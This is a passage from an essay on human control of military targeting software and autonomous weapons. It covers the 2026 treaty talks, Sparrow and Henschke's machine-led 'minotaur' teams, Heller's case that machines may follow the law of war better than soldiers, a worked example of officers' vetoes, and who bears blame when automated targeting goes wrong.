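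The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Their decisions require consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. On 21 November the members gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

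Even a binding version might do little for the people on a list like Lavender's. Its additional safeguards might apply to a drone that attacks a tank unaided but not to software that proposes names for a human to approve at a glance, although the law of war applies to both. Several of those safeguards would suit decision support well. Under the December draft, for example, states were to limit the number of attacks a system can make by itself and reduce automation bias as far as possible. For decision support, the equivalent of the limit on attacks would be a limit on how many recommendations each reviewer receives in an hour.

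### Sparrow and Henschke's minotaurs

Scharre wants people to remain involved in attacks as moral agents and fail-safes, even where machines take over the operator's work. Sparrow and Henschke doubt that people will stay in charge. They expect many future teams to resemble the minotaur, the Greek monster with a bull's head on a man's body, with software making the decisions and people carrying them out.

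They base this on which tasks are hard to automate. Software can already do much of the thinking in warfare, such as combining sensor data and ranking targets, while robots still struggle with mud, stairs and unfamiliar objects. An army can therefore replace the officer who assigns targets sooner than the soldiers who haul and load the gun. The same pattern already exists in Amazon's warehouses, where algorithms decide what to ship and where to store it, and people fetch the items because their hands are better than a robot's. Drones are less of an exception than they seem, because flying through open air avoids most of the physical problems that robots face on land.

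If the software usually draws on better information than soldiers have, a soldier who ignores its warnings puts the whole squad at risk. Soldiers gradually come to treat its advice as an order, even if nobody has told them to obey it. Sparrow and Henschke suspect this has already happened with C-RAM, Scharre's model of good teaming. They argue that the machine is in charge if its operator is unlikely ever to contradict it.

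Sparrow and Henschke see a strong moral case for teams in which a machine directs people, because such teams could win battles and prevent friendly-fire deaths. They take seriously the objection that letting a machine send people to their deaths treats them as mere tools. But human generals also send soldiers to their deaths, and soldiers can't always demand reasons. Sparrow and Henschke therefore find it hard to say exactly why it would be worse for a machine to do this, though they still sense that something would be wrong with it.

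Scharre's three roles suggest that even when software has taken over the operator's task of assigning targets to gun crews, a commander can still decide whether the attack is justified and halt it if something goes wrong. Sparrow and Henschke partly concede this when they say that a machine-led team may itself be under human command. But a commander can exercise that judgement only with the evidence, time and power to refuse. Someone who has an hour to sign a finished plan for 400 strikes is formally in charge but may have less influence over any one strike than the software does.

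The C-RAM criticism also goes a little too far. If the recommendations are almost always right, an operator who almost never refuses one may still be judging them, as the first of the two officers was. Only a test with wrong recommendations could show whether C-RAM operators would catch them.

### Heller's case for better machines

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, rejects the idea that human decisions deserve special protection. The paper closed a symposium on a 2023 article. In replies published in 2024, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic had defended the human role on moral grounds, and Marta Bo had questioned whether comparing people with machines made sense at all.

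Under Heller's standard, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon would follow the law of war at least as well as human soldiers would there, and the state that wants to use it has to show this. Heller thinks machines could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a city.

Heller argues that people do badly in combat because of bias, exhaustion and above all fear, and that training does little to correct this. Exercises cannot give soldiers a realistic fear of death, whereas a machine has no fear and can practise far more situations. The law also relies largely on things anyone can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and someone who wants to surrender has to raise his hands or show a white flag. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic", and asks what the moral objection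 to using machines would be if they eventually apply it better than people do and kill fewer civilians.

Schwarz and Renic answer that machines have no conception of the value of life or the horror of a violent death. They also doubt that programming a weapon in advance is morally the same as deciding to kill at the moment of the attack. Heller replies that they never explain why understanding the value of life and the horror of violent death would make war less brutal, since people who understand both have committed atrocities throughout history.

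Heller is right to press the point. Someone who thinks a human must decide even if more civilians die should say so openly, and say how many more. But Scharre's encounter with the little girl is a difficult case for Heller. Scharre held back although he believed the rules allowed him to fire. Heller argues that sparing people whom the law allows soldiers to kill is more likely to make war less humane, because of unintended consequences. That is hard to believe when the person spared is a child. A programmer could forbid a weapon to fire at children, but would have to think of this beforehand, while a soldier can recognise an unforeseen reason for mercy on the spot.

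Bo replies on more practical grounds that the law requires more than recognising objects, and that data from tests may not predict performance in a new war. She adds that machine errors are hard to compare with human ones when statistics on human errors are missing. Heller answers that psychologists have studied human decisions under stress, that armies know how accurately soldiers shoot, and that training can't prepare soldiers for every situation either.

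These answers support Heller's general case, but they make it hard for any particular weapon to pass Heller's test, because a state would have to compare the weapon with soldiers in the same conditions, and armies publish almost no error rates for either. The argument about visible signs is much stronger for distinction than for proportionality, because a camera can't show whether destroying a launcher is worth the expected deaths of two neighbours.

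Bo adds that armies mostly use AI alongside people, so the important question is how they arrange the work. Heller agrees that the question matters, but replies that automation bias does harm only when the machine's advice is wrong. When the advice is right, the danger is that a person will ignore it. Heller concludes that people belong in the loop only when an army can't trust the machine. This is sound if the army knows whether it can. Software that was reliable last month may not be after snow falls or the enemy changes its camouflage, and people may be slow to notice.

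### A veto that makes results worse

Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 strikes on rocket launchers, and 20 of the targets are really civilian trucks. An officer working alone on the same reports would have made 40 such mistakes. The officer vetoes 50 of the machine's recommendations, stopping two wrongful strikes and 48 correct ones. Should the officer keep the veto?

A veto can only stop a strike, so it can't directly cause a wrongful one. It does harm when it lets a launcher escape and the launcher kills people. If each wrongful strike would have killed three civilians, the officer's vetoes saved six people. But if one in six of the 48 escaped launchers later hits a town and kills two people, 16 die, ten more than the vetoes saved. The vetoes would have saved lives overall if the escaped launchers had killed fewer than six people in total.

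On Heller's argument, the army should remove the veto for such targets once it has shown that these figures are reliable. A defender of human moral agency could answer that the army itself would have killed the six people, while the enemy killed the 16. Many people think killing civilians by mistake is worse than failing to save them, and the law of war forbids attacks on civilians but doesn't require an army to destroy every launcher. This justifies accepting some additional deaths, though surely not any number, because an army also has a duty to protect the people in the town.

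A fail-safe could be needed because the figures hold only for the conditions in which they were measured. In new terrain the machine's 20 mistakes might become 200. But this officer catches only one mistake in ten, and at that rate 180 would still get through. The power to halt the whole system would give better protection, especially if the officer could use regular checks on its results to decide when to halt it.

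The army could also narrow the veto by letting the officer stop a strike only for a reason the software couldn't have known, such as a report that a family is sheltering nearby. This might prevent many of the bad vetoes and keep the good ones, but the army would have to test it. If no version of the veto improves results, the case for removing it is strong for missiles in flight or launchers in open country. The case is weaker for trucks in a town, where misidentification is more likely and someone still has to weigh the harm to bystanders. A person can weigh that harm in advance only if the circumstances are predictable.

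### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person's apparent failure protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a valve the signal to close. The operators wrongly took it to mean that the valve had closed, and they received much of the blame for the accident.

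Requiring human approval could be a deliberate way to create this position. If software picks the target, hides the alternatives and gives a person 20 seconds to approve the choice, the approver's name will still be on file. In that case, promising that a human always makes the final decision protects the system more than it protects the people near the target.

Elish's account, in which the operator takes the blame, does not fully fit what happened after some real mistakes. The inquiries into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had followed its training and procedures, and they criticised the system and the way the Army used it. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Nobody may be blamed at all, particularly when an armed force investigates itself. That is no better for the victims' families, who may never learn who was responsible.

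The usual reply is that commanders remain responsible for the arrangement itself. The December draft by the GGE on LAWS says responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and requires a responsible chain of human command. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to hold someone further up the chain responsible for what machines decide. This seems fair, because whoever set the 20 seconds, chose what the screen would show and demanded more targets did have control. An approver who skipped a check they had time to make would still share the blame.

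Turning that responsibility into legal liability is harder. Commanders can be criminally liable for failing to act when they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes. But an honest misidentification is usually not a war crime, so the commander may have no crime to answer for. The state may owe compensation, but it may be that no individual faces any consequence for a checking process that was bound to fail.

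An army could make the commander's responsibility more than nominal by requiring a named officer to approve the process before anyone uses it. The officer would record the time allowed for each target, the evidence shown on the screen, and the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers caught in tests. If reviewers had caught only one in five wrong recommendations and the officer approved the process anyway, investigators would know whom to question after a wrongful strike.
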